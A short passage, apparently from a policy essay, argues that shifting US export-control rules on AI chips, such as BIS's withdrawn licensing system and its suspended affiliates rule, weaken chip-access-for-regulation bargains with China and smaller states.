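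American policy has also changed often enough to make the controls less useful as a threat or a reward. BIS announced a worldwide licensing system in January 2025, said in May that it would not enforce the system, and formally withdrew it in November 2026. After trade talks with China, BIS also suspended for a year a rule extending restrictions to companies at least half-owned by restricted firms, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025).

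Such changes would weaken an arrangement like Belfield's, which offers access to chips in return for regulation. A state will accept limits on its own training in exchange for chips only if it expects the access to last. China refused H200s it could have bought lawfully, so threatening to withhold them again would have little effect on it. Smaller states with no equivalent of Huawei or SMIC have fewer alternatives, so the offer of a reliable supply is still likely to matter to them.
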